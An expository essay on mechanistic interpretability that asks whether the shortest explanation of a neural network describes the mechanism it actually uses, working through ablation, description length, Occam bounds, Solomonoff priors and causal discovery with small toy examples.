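# Whether the Shortest Explanation of a Neural Network Is the Mechanism It Uses

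## What a short explanation and a mechanism are

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to find out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and researchers then have to reconstruct the algorithm those numbers carry out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this problem using three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how that algorithm is physically implemented. Researchers know a neural network's implementation, since they can read every number and rerun every computation exactly, but they don't know its algorithm.

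Researchers looking for the mechanism behind a network's behaviour often find several candidate explanations, and they commonly keep the shortest. It is a separate question whether the shortest candidate is also the procedure the network carries out, and stating that question precisely requires a few definitions.

### Networks, circuits and two ways of interfering

A network is a chain of functions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) numbers the input as layer 0, and each later layer applies its own function to the previous layer's values until the last layer produces the output. Training sets the *weights*, while the *activations* are the values at each layer for a particular input. The network's computational graph has a node for every operation and an arrow for every flow of values, and anyone who has the weights has the whole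 graph.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a graph that is fairly convenient to study. Its layers contain attention heads, which mostly move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the state at any layer as the initial encoding of the text plus a sum of contributions, one per component. We can ask what happens when one term is removed, though removing it also alters later terms because later components read the total.

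A *circuit* is a subgraph of this graph that is supposed to produce some behaviour. The textbook example is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads and the connection between them, in a model that may have hundreds of heads. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and, some lines later, "Ada" again. The earlier head has marked each position with the word just before it, so the position of "Lovelace" is marked with "Ada". At the second "Ada", the later head gives most of its attention weight to positions marked with "Ada" and raises the probability of the word there, "Lovelace".

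Researchers test such proposals by interfering with the network, for example by *ablation*, which removes a part's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism, which may be spread over neurons in several layers. Setting that mechanism to zero should change the output wherever the network relies on the fact and leave every other output unchanged. The second condition is needed because an ablation that damages every output doesn't show where the fact is stored.

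*Activation patching* takes an activation from a run on one input and writes it into a run on another. Suppose a chat model refuses one request and complies with a second. A researcher saves the activation at some layer during the refusal, inserts it at the same layer while the model processes the second request, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the model now refuses, that layer has some influence on refusal. Joshi and colleagues, who use refusal as their worked example, conclude only that intervening at that place changes refusal under the conditions tested. In their view, the researcher still hasn't shown that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

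### An algorithm and a mapping

An explanation of a network consists of a proposed algorithm and a mapping from the algorithm's steps to parts or states of the network. Without the mapping, the explanation only describes what the network achieves, and many different algorithms can fit that description.

Two sorting programs can compute the same function in different ways. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results. If both start with the list 3, 1, 2, 0, bubble sort has 1, 2, 0, 3 after its first pass, while merge sort has 1, 3, 0, 2 after sorting the two halves. Both finish with 0, 1, 2, 3, and they agree on every other list too. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019) uses sorting as an example of multiple realisability, the philosophers' term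 for one function that many different processes can perform.

If someone explains a running copy of merge sort as bubble sort, the explanation has perfect *behavioural faithfulness* because its outputs always match the program's. It lacks *mechanistic faithfulness*, which requires the internal steps to match too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this property explanatory faithfulness and define it by degrees, according to how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer over some range of inputs. They also require the causal structure to agree at every stage, which is a stronger demand. Suppose we overwrite the last item with −1 in each of the halfway states above and let the programs continue. Bubble sort (in the usual version, which leaves settled items alone) ends with 0, 1, 2, −1, while merge sort ends with 0, −1, 1, 3, so the result shows which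 algorithm was running.

### Mechanisms and the two-path network

Barez and colleagues use *mechanism* for the organisation of activations, representational units or transformations that together produce a behaviour. This definition is causal, and Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers make causal claims whenever they write that a head mediates a behaviour or a circuit computes a function. They sort the evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association. For example, activations at a layer might predict refusal, but an earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the refusal. Interventions, on the second rung, can rule this out. The top rung is counterfactuals about a single case, such as which change of activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it did not refuse. Evidence from a lower rung does not support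 a claim on a higher one. In this report, a mechanism is therefore the set of parts and causal relations that produce a behaviour, as shown by what changes when someone changes the parts.

A very small network can show the difference between a mechanism and the other things a short explanation might describe. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. Path one computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The result is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Path two has the same weights, so it computes the same thing. The last layer joins the paths with OR, so the output is 1 if either path outputs 1.

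The shortest account of the outputs is "*a* AND *b*". The smallest working circuit is a single path. Either path gives the right answer on all four inputs on its own, so size does not settle which one to pick. The mechanism has both paths and the OR. The table shows the output on the input *a* = *b* = 1 after various ablations, for the actual network and for three rival explanations.

| Ablation | Actual network | Only path one matters | Only path two matters | Path two copies path one |
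|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path one set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Path two set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who looks only at the intact network cannot tell the four columns apart. Someone who removes one path at a time can reject all three rivals, but might then conclude that neither path matters, since the output never changed. Only the bottom row shows that this conclusion is wrong. The completeness test makes this kind of check systematically, by removing the same parts from a circuit and from the whole network and comparing the results. A similar problem arises in large models. Barez and colleagues note that when causal tracing points to an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris, it is hard to tell whether that MLP is sufficient or is one of several mechanisms doing the job jointly.

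Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot separate an *equivalence class*. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at, weighing and lifting the filings reveal no difference between them, but a magnet does. They conclude that evidence identifies a class of explanations but no unique truth within it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more confident. They hold that a well-trained network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, and that an account which predicts the activations layer after layer is probably close to it, since such success would otherwise be a miracle. The two-path network casts doubt on the second claim. An account on which only path one matters predicts every activation in path one exactly, and even those in path two, because they are the same numbers. There may well be one fact about the mechanism,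 as there is here by construction, but many successful predictions can still fail to establish what it is.

### Description length

"Shortest" needs a unit, and the usual one is the bit. The *description length* of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in an agreed language. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to Jorma Rissanen's work of 1978, applies this to the choice between hypotheses. In its simplest form one picks the hypothesis H that minimises

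L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of the data D once the hypothesis is available to help encode them. This is a *two-part code*. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present it as a message. Bob has a set of inputs, and Alice wants to send him the corresponding labels. She sends a model first and then the labels, encoded with the model's help. An outcome to which the model gives probability Q costs −log₂ Q bits, so a coin-flip costs 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand surprise about 10. A more elaborate model lengthens the first part of the message and has to earn that back in the second.

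Suppose a network computes AND on 1,000 random pairs of binary inputs but gets ten wrong. Without a model, Alice needs 1,000 bits to send the outputs. With one, she can name "AND" in 4 bits, because there are sixteen possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. She then needs about 10 bits to give the number of errors and about 78 to say where they are, for a total of about 92 bits. The label for "always 0" is equally short, but that hypothesis gets about 250 outputs wrong, and correcting them brings the total above 800 bits.

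For a trained network, researchers have to decide what counts as H and what counts as D. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats the network's behaviour as the data and the interpretation as the hypothesis. L(H) then measures the explanation's complexity, and L(D | H) measures its faithfulness, as the length of the corrections needed to make it match the network. Researchers must still choose which facts about the network go into D, and that choice largely determines what the shortest explanation can explain.

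If D contains only outputs, it does not show the two paths. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that yields it. This length depends only on the function, so a network with one path and a network with two have the same description length if they compute the same function.

Activations are a richer choice for D. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) measures how many bits it takes to transmit a network's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. With activations in D, an explanation of the two-path network must cover both paths. But the false explanation "path two copies path one" fits the activations as well as the true one, because the recorded values are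 identical either way. Braun and colleagues use the weights instead, looking for simple components that add up to the network's parameters, with as few as possible active on each input. They sometimes also train the components to match the network's hidden activations, because otherwise the components might produce the same outputs by a different computation.

D can also contain the network's responses to interventions. Gauderis and colleagues allow faithfulness to be measured on natural inputs alone or on interventional data as well. For the two-path network, the four inputs under the four conditions in the table give sixteen outputs. The account "*a* AND *b*, whatever anyone ablates" gets fifteen of them right. Stating this account and correcting its one error takes roughly 12 bits: 4 for the function, about 4 for the number of exceptions and 4 to locate the exception. The true mechanism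 has three gates, which take 12 bits at 4 bits each, and Alice must still specify the wires. The wrong account is therefore shorter, even though the data include the decisive experiment. If the record were a hundred times longer, with the same proportions, the exceptions would take over 500 bits, and the wrong account would be much longer than the true one.

So the explanation that the two-part code selects depends on how many interventions someone chose to record, which is not a fact about the network. Gauderis and colleagues avoid adding the two terms for a related reason. The usual sum suits noisy data, where some misfit is expected. A network's computation is fully available and has no noise in that sense, so they set a limit on unfaithfulness and look for the least complex explanation within it. A limit of zero errors on the sixteen outputs rules out "*a* AND *b*".

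### Three claims about the shortest explanation

People who prefer a short explanation may be claiming that it predicts best, that it is the easiest to use, or that it describes the mechanism the network uses. These claims need different arguments, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

The claim about prediction has the longest history, and MDL is one way to make it exact. Yang and colleagues give recent evidence for a version of it. They encode training labels in blocks, each with the help of a network trained on the earlier blocks, and count how many more bits this takes than the finished network would need. On two standard image datasets, this excess tracked the networks' generalisation error with correlations above 0.9. They also note that researchers still dispute whether Occam-style reasoning holds for networks with far more parameters than their data require. In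 any case, the hypothesis in their experiments is a network that predicts image labels, whereas an interpretability researcher's hypothesis is an explanation that predicts a network's behaviour. A short explanation can do this very well. For example, "*a* AND *b*" predicts the behaviour of the intact two-path network without error.

Ease of use also depends on the user. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues account for this in their measure. One term measures how much it takes to describe the network's parts and wiring, and another measures how much it takes to relate those parts to human concepts. Reducing the first term can increase the second. An explanation may also be the easiest to use because it leaves out detail its user doesn't need. Someone who only wants to know what the two-path network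 will output doesn't need to know about a second path.

If the shortest explanation describes what the network does, it should correctly predict what happens when someone changes the network. An engineer who relies on the smallest working circuit to stop the two-path network from ever answering 1 will delete path one, but the network will still answer 1 through the other path.

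## What the argument from simplicity supports

Occam's razor is the maxim that, other things being equal, one should prefer the simpler hypothesis. Its clearest mathematical support is a theorem about prediction that goes back to *Occam's Razor* (1987), by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues. They showed that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations is also a fast method for learning.

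### The Occam bound

Suppose a hypothesis takes k bits to write down and gives the right answer on all of m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples is then at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where δ is the risk one accepts that the sample was misleading. To apply this to a neural network, we take the explanation as the hypothesis and the network's own outputs as the right answers. Say an explanation of 100 bits matches the network on 10,000 inputs, and we accept a risk of 0.01. Then k ln 2 is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and their sum divided by 10,000 is about 0.7%. That is a strong result for such weak premises.

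Langford (2005) gives a general form of the proof in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it is right on all m random examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Searching through many hypotheses raises the chance that a wrong one will fit all the examples, so the proof assigns each k-bit hypothesis a share δ · 2^(−k) of the total allowed risk δ. These shares add up to at most δ in a language where no complete description is also the beginning of a longer one. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ · 2^(−k) and solving for ε gives the formula.

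The argument requires that the examples be independent draws from one distribution and that the researcher fix the description language before seeing them. In *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their textbook on learning theory, Kearns and Vazirani measure the error on the same distribution that supplied the examples, and they call the result a justification of the principle "albeit in a restricted setting". So an explanation that matched a chat model on 10,000 ordinary questions is not guaranteed to match it on jailbreaks.

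The proof doesn't refer to how the right answers came about, so the bound is very general but can't support a claim about mechanism. In the two-path network, where either of two identical paths is enough to compute AND, the rule "*a* AND *b*" takes 4 bits. If the four inputs are equally likely and the rule matches on 30 random ones, the bound on its error rate (again with δ = 0.01) is 24.6%. A wrong rule would fail on at least one of the four inputs, giving an error rate of at least 25%, so we can be 99% confident that the rule is exactly right. But we would have made the same 30 observations on a network with one path, or with ten.

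We could also include interventions in the sample. Suppose the network has ten redundant paths, and each example consists of an input and a random choice of paths to delete, where each path is deleted with probability one half. The explanation "*a* AND *b*, whichever paths are deleted" then fails only when both inputs are 1 and all ten paths are deleted. This happens once in 4,096 examples, or 0.02% of the time, far below the 0.7% that counted as a good guarantee earlier. The bound limits the average error rate, and the experiment that exposes the mechanism may be too rare to affect that average.

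The bound also does little to distinguish between two short explanations. Suppose another explanation takes 120 bits and matches the network on the same 10,000 inputs. The upper limit on its error rate is 0.88% instead of 0.74%, but it may be that neither explanation ever makes a mistake. Kearns and Vazirani's theorem needs only a hypothesis whose length grows more slowly than the number of examples, not the shortest one, and they note that finding the shortest is often computationally hard.

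### Whether simplicity does the work

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the theorem but argues that simplicity has little to do with why it holds. The proof requires only that the set of candidate rules be small, and short descriptions form a small set because there are few short strings. In a deliberately absurd example, he numbers all the possible rules and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For m = 5 the serial number already has more than 2,000 digits, so most of these rules are enormously long. But with 10,000 examples there are only 1,229 such primes. If one of the listed rules fits every example, the same argument limits its error to about 0.12% at the same confidence, which is a tighter limit than the one for the 100-bit explanation.

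Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, reaches a similar conclusion within PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the framework to which the theorem belongs. He describes an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses and, he says, needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that there is no most complex hypothesis when descriptions can be of any length. They also point out that a list of complex rules is useful only if it includes a correct one, and that a researcher would need to know a lot about the answer to draw up such a list. Descriptions do have a minimum length, so a researcher can start with the shortest hypotheses and raise the limit until one fits. Shalizi isn't persuaded that the anti-Occam algorithm is ill-defined. He thinks that it depends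 on the choice of representation, but that the Occam algorithm does too.

That reply seems to me the best defence of the razor as a way of searching, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard it as pragmatic. They quote Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, thinks the learning-theory results do provide a qualified epistemic justification. The dispute is about hypotheses that predict labels, not about what happens inside a network.

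### Solomonoff's prior and its language

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 approach gives simplicity a larger role by building it into the starting probabilities. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, defines his prior using a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a string is the probability that the machine's output begins with that string when fair coin flips determine each bit of the program. Each program of k bits has probability 2^(−k), so strings with short programs receive most of the probability.

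*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, which is a weighted average over a pool of predictors. A predictor's loss is the number of bits needed to encode what actually happens using its probabilities. If one member of the pool has weight 2^(−k), the average gives every sequence at least 2^(−k) times the probability that this member gives it, so the average's total loss is at most k bits more than the member's. With k = 100, the difference is at most 100 bits, whether there are ten observations or ten billion. This holds for every sequence, without assuming that examples are independent or that the world is simple.

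No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, a limit that Sterkenburg traces to an argument by Hilary Putnam. Given any such predictor, we can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit that the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it. Therefore, no one can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

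The choice of machine is the more immediate difficulty for someone comparing two explanations. Defenders of the prior usually answer with the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages, there is a constant b such that the shortest descriptions of any object in the two languages differ in length by at most b bits. We can turn a description in one language into one in the other by putting a fixed-length interpreter in front of it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as its example, and acknowledges that the constant may be large, though it stops mattering for long enough strings.

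Explanations of networks are often too short for the constant in the invariance theorem to be negligible. Suppose explanation A takes 100 bits and explanation B takes 120. In a new language where the single bit 0 means B and every other description is a 1 followed by the old description, B takes 1 bit and A takes 101. The invariance theorem holds for these two languages with a constant of 119 bits, nearly six times the original gap between A and B. The new language is contrived, but the theorem doesn't exclude it, and choosing which language to measure length in is a separate problem.

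Data can correct a badly chosen prior in many settings. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) describes how Bayesian updating eventually overrides the difference between two description languages. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that the ideal priors converge in a specific sense as data accumulate, but that their computable approximations, which are the only usable versions, don't always do so. Sterkenburg adds that for any two predictors of Solomonoff's kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

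This convergence does not help when rival explanations predict the same data. Suppose A and B describe different mechanisms with identical outputs. In the old language, the prior odds are 2^20 to 1 in favour of A, or about a million to one. In the new language, they are 2^100 to 1 in favour of B. Each observed output has the same probability under both explanations, so a billion observations leave both sets of odds unchanged. Only an experiment for which A and B predict different results can change them.

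### What training favours

Shortness would be evidence about mechanisms if training tended to produce short ones. There is good evidence for something close to this. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take seven binary inputs and give one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. The probability P(f) of getting a function *f* fell off exponentially with its complexity, roughly as

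P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and K(f) is an estimate of complexity based on how far a compression method of the Lempel–Ziv family shortens the list of 128 outputs.

The same bias carried over to trained networks. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training half perfectly does no better than chance on the rest. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. To check that the simplicity bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it by giving networks with tanh units much larger initial weights. These networks still fitted the training data but generalised significantly worse on simple targets. On very complex targets, every network did badly.

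A bias toward simplicity has to be very strong to offset the greater number of complex functions. Even in the weakened networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and in these networks the probability of each function didn't fall steeply enough to make up for that. In the normal networks the two effects roughly cancelled, so all levels of complexity were about equally likely before training. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore describe the bias as soft, not as a rule that selects the simplest function. The bias can also overshoot, as in the experiments with the strong bias, where the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target.

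All these results concern functions rather than the mechanisms that compute them. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by the labels it gives, and P(f) is the total probability of all the weight settings that produce those labels. One-path and two-path networks for AND count towards the same total, and we can't tell from the total how much each kind contributes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* states a similar restriction in a footnote, which says that its measure counts predictive compression, not information at the level of representations.

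A simple function can also have a very large implementation. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network able to fit the data. Parameter count is a crude measure of description length, since many parameters may do nothing or repeat one another. Still, nothing obvious forces a network with so many spare parameters to implement the function compactly.

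Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) measured the length of the network itself in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started from small recurrent networks that perfectly predict the next symbol in a formal language, and used a genetic algorithm to modify them under several objectives. The perfect network for strings of matched parentheses takes 113 bits. Under the MDL objective, with the network as the hypothesis, the search ended with a 113-bit network and an almost optimal test loss. Under the common penalty on squared weights, it ended with a 1,140-bit network and a test loss 10.7% above the optimum.

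This is about as favourable to short networks as evidence gets, at least on the matter of prediction. It also suggests that the usual training penalties don't lead to the shortest implementation. (The networks are tiny, and nobody trains language models with a genetic algorithm, but the researchers also found that gradient descent with the usual penalties drifted away from perfect solutions.)

Their result for strings that mix parentheses and square brackets is harder to reconcile with recovering a mechanism. The perfect network takes 579 bits to describe, and the MDL search moved from it to a 327-bit network. The shorter network needs about 9 more bits to encode the training data but saves 252 bits on its own description, so its total description length is about 243 bits lower. Its test loss is 2% above the optimum, so it is not an exact solution. Now suppose we wanted to explain the 579-bit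 network. Its output probabilities match those of the language exactly, so samples from the language are as good as samples from the network. Applying the two-part code to those samples would give us the 327-bit network, which predicts well but describes a different mechanism.

### When simplicity is evidence

Peter Grünwald, one of the main theorists of MDL, presents the principle as a strategy. When data are scarce, nobody can estimate a complex model reliably, so it is wise to use a simple one and allow more complexity as data accumulate. One can follow this policy while believing that the truth is very complicated. Shalizi makes the related point that a model known to be wrong may predict better than the correct one if the correct one is too hard to fit. For example, given ten noisy points from a wavy curve, a straight line may well give the best predictions.

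An interpretability researcher is rarely short of data, because running the network again gives another 10,000 noise-free examples. This removes much of the strategic case for staying with a simple model. The remaining reasons are limited computing budgets and human patience.

In 1999, Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor that people often confuse. In the first, if two models are equally accurate on new data, the simpler one is preferable because simplicity is valuable in itself. In the second, if two models are equally accurate on the training data, the simpler one is preferable because it will supposedly do better on new data. Domingos accepted the first and rejected the second as a general rule. The *no free lunch* theorem is part of the reason for caution. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learning method does equally badly, so a preference for simplicity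 can help only where the target functions tend to be simple.

The philosopher Elliott Sober likewise holds that parsimony is evidence only when background facts about the subject make it so. If two students hand in essays with the same peculiar mistakes, the match is far more probable if they shared a single source than if they worked separately. The hypothesis with fewer causes is better here because of what we know about essays. The analogous inference for the two-path network, that one path copies the other, goes wrong because training pushed both paths towards the same function, so a match is unsurprising even if the paths are independent.

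*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) quotes David MacKay's claim that coherent Bayesian inference contains Occam's razor "automatically and quantitatively", through the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis implies that removing an attention head will leave a score unchanged, while a more flexible one gives equal probability to a drop of each whole number of points from 0 to 9. If the score doesn't change, the Bayes factor is 10 to 1 for the rigid hypothesis, because it gave that result a probability of 1 and the flexible one gave it 1/10. When two hypotheses give the observed data the same probability, the factor is 1, even if one is much longer.

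Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, asks how a fixed bias towards simplicity could help anyone find a truth that may be complex, and finds the textbook answers "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". He instead counts how many times an inquirer has to reverse an opinion before settling on the truth. A researcher who assumes at each stage that a behaviour depends only on the paths found so far has to change their mind once for each new path discovered. A colleague who guesses at undiscovered paths may have to withdraw the guess when nothing turns up, and then reinstate it when something does. This is a reason to begin with the short explanation, provided the researcher goes on experimenting.

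### Cancelling paths

Causal discovery is the field in which people most directly use simplicity to infer mechanisms. Its practitioners try to work out from data which variables influence which, often without being able to run experiments. They draw a hypothesis as a graph with an arrow for each direct influence. A graph fits the data if every statistical independence it implies holds in the data. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it always fits, and choosing between graphs requires a further criterion. The rule of *frugality* is to pick the fitting graph with the fewest arrows. This rule finds the true graph if every other graph that fits has more arrows.

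Here is a case where it fails. X raises Z by one unit for each unit of its own, Z lowers Y by one unit, and X also raises Y directly by one unit:

Z = X + noise
Y = X − Z + noise.

Substituting the first equation into the second cancels X and leaves Y equal to its own noise minus the noise in Z. If the noise terms are independent of X and of each other, X and Y are statistically independent, even though X influences Y along two routes. X and Y are each correlated with Z, and they become correlated with each other when we hold Z fixed in the analysis. The true graph has three arrows, but the graph X → Z ← Y accounts for this pattern with two, and no other graph with so few arrows fits. The graph with the fewest arrows therefore omits the real arrow from X to Y and reverses the one from Z to Y.

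More observations can't distinguish the two graphs. Suppose X and both noise terms follow the standard normal distribution. Then the false graph reproduces the distribution of the data exactly if Y is independent of X and has variance 2, and Z equals X − Y/2 plus noise of variance 1/2. The two graphs differ only in their predictions about interventions.

| What the researcher does | True graph | Sparsest graph |
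|---|---|---|
| Observes X and Y | No correlation | No correlation |
| Raises Z from 0 to 1 | Y falls by 1 on average | Y does not change |
| Holds Z at 0 and raises X from 0 to 1 | Y rises by 1 on average | Y does not change |
| Raises Y from 0 to 1 | Z does not change | Z falls by 1/2 on average |

In the terms of Pearl's ladder, frugality takes a researcher from associations to claims about interventions, and an assumption fills the gap. The usual defence of that assumption is that an exact cancellation would be a freak coincidence, because coefficients picked at random almost never cancel. (Causal-discovery researchers call the absence of such coincidences "faithfulness", which is a different thing from the faithfulness of an explanation.)

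I doubt that the defence carries over to trained networks, because training can select for coefficients that cancel. If a is the effect of X on Z, b is the effect of Z on Y, and c is the direct effect of X on Y, then the total effect of X on Y is c + ab. If the training objective rewards a network for making Y independent of X, gradient descent will reduce (c + ab)² towards zero. That expression is zero wherever c = −ab, and almost none of those solutions have c = 0. Unless something else in training shrinks the weights, the network will usually end up with direct and indirect effects that are both nonzero and cancel.

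However, the researcher has advantages that an epidemiologist lacks. The computational graph is already known, so the researcher doesn't have to infer from correlations whether X connects directly to Y. Interventions are easy, exact and repeatable on the same input. In a noiseless version of the example, Z equals X and Y is always 0, so the shortest account of the output is that it never changes. But setting Z to 0 in a single run with X = 1 changes Y to 1.

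However, knowing how a network's components are connected isn't enough to identify the mechanism it uses. In a transformer, nearly every component can affect every later one through the residual stream, so there are very many possible influences. Researchers can't test every combination of interventions either, because even a hundred attention heads have 2^100 subsets, or about 10^30. Simplicity can still help them decide which hypotheses to test first.

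### Sparsity and hidden variables

The wiring is also unsuitable for many purposes because it connects individual neurons, while the variables in a useful explanation may correspond to patterns across many neurons. Some theorems show that sparsity can identify such hidden variables. In the simplest case, each activation vector is a linear combination of at most s directions from a known dictionary. If every set of 2s directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, only one choice of directions and nonzero coefficients produces a given vector. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions that equals zero without all its coefficients being zero, which linear independence rules out.

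Theorems for unknown dictionaries require more conditions, including data that cover enough combinations of active directions. They recover the directions only up to order and scale. For nonlinear mixtures, the conditions typically include independent hidden variables, a smooth and invertible mixture, and a pattern of influences that singles out each variable. The variables in an explanation also depend on how complicated a translation from activations the researcher allows.

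Each of these theorems assumes that the network's representation is sparse, and finding a sparse description doesn't show that the assumption holds. For example, with two neurons and a dictionary containing the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) can be described using either one active direction or two. If the network never uses more than one variable at a time, the theorem applies with s = 1, and the one-direction description is correct. But if the network represents *a* on the first neuron and *b* on the second, and both are present, the sparser description merges two variables into one. A researcher can check by setting the first neuron to 0. If *a* and *b* are separate variables, the later layers should then respond as they do to an ordinary input that contains only *b*.

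## Counting the length of an explanation

The arguments from simplicity started from given lengths, such as 100 or 120 bits. To use them, a researcher has to calculate the lengths, which means deciding what to count. Leaving out one item can change which of two explanations is shorter.

### An itemised length

An explanation consists of an algorithm and a mapping from the algorithm to the network, and its length includes the bits needed to describe both. We describe the algorithm by listing its operations and the wiring between them. We describe the mapping by specifying which part of the network carries out each operation and how to read that part's state. We then add the bits needed to correct whatever the explanation gets wrong.

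The two-path network has two identical paths that each compute AND, and a final OR that joins them. It is small enough for a full count. Its record has sixteen outputs, one for each combination of four inputs and four ablation conditions. Suppose our language allows up to four gates of sixteen types, and each gate can read *a*, *b* or either of the first two gates. The table compares the true mechanism with the false account that the output is "*a* AND *b*" under all four ablation conditions.

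| Item | True mechanism (bits) | False account (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gates | 2 | 2 |
| Type of each gate | 12 | 4 |
| Wiring | 12 | 4 |
| Which unit carries out each gate | 6 | 0 |
| Whether a 1 in that unit means true or false | 3 | 0 |
| Number of errors | 4 | 4 |
| Location of the errors | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 39 | 18 |

The false account is shorter because it has one gate instead of three and refers to nothing inside the network, so it needs no mapping. If it keeps getting one output in sixteen wrong as the record grows, the true mechanism is shorter by the time there are 96 outputs. If we had counted only gate types and errors, 32 outputs would have been enough.

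In a large network, the mapping can take far more bits than the algorithm. If a model has 144 attention heads, naming the two in its induction circuit takes about 14 bits. Now suppose we also want to write down the directions in the residual stream through which the earlier head passes information to the later one. With 64 directions of 768 numbers each, at 8 bits per number, this takes 393,216 bits. A reader who already has the network's weights may not need the list, since we can name the head and let the reader look up its directions. So a description length means little until we say what the reader already has. (The size of the mapping matters even more when several rival algorithms fit the same network.)

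We can also measure description length without writing down a hypothesis, by encoding data in blocks as Yang and colleagues did. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends this method, called prequential coding, for studying fine-tuned networks. The sender never transmits the model, because the receiver can train the same one on the earlier blocks. Since the message doesn't include an explanation, the method doesn't help someone who has to judge one.

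### Entities, bits and programs

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes several measures of simplicity that may rank explanations differently. *Parsimony* is the number of entities an explanation posits. *Conciseness* is its description length in bits, relative to a background theory. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

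Suppose a network takes ten binary inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. We could explain it as a lookup table with an entry for each of the 1,024 possible inputs, or as a chain of nine XOR gates, where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The table is more parsimonious because it is one entity and the chain is nine. But the chain is more concise. Each gate takes 4 bits for its type and 5 for each of its two inputs, so the chain takes 126 bits, while the table takes 1,024. The two differ little in Kolmogorov complexity, since a very short program can print either one. To print the table, the program counts the 1s in the binary form of each number from 0 to 1,023 and checks whether the count is odd. All these figures are the same whether the network has memorised a table or runs a chain.

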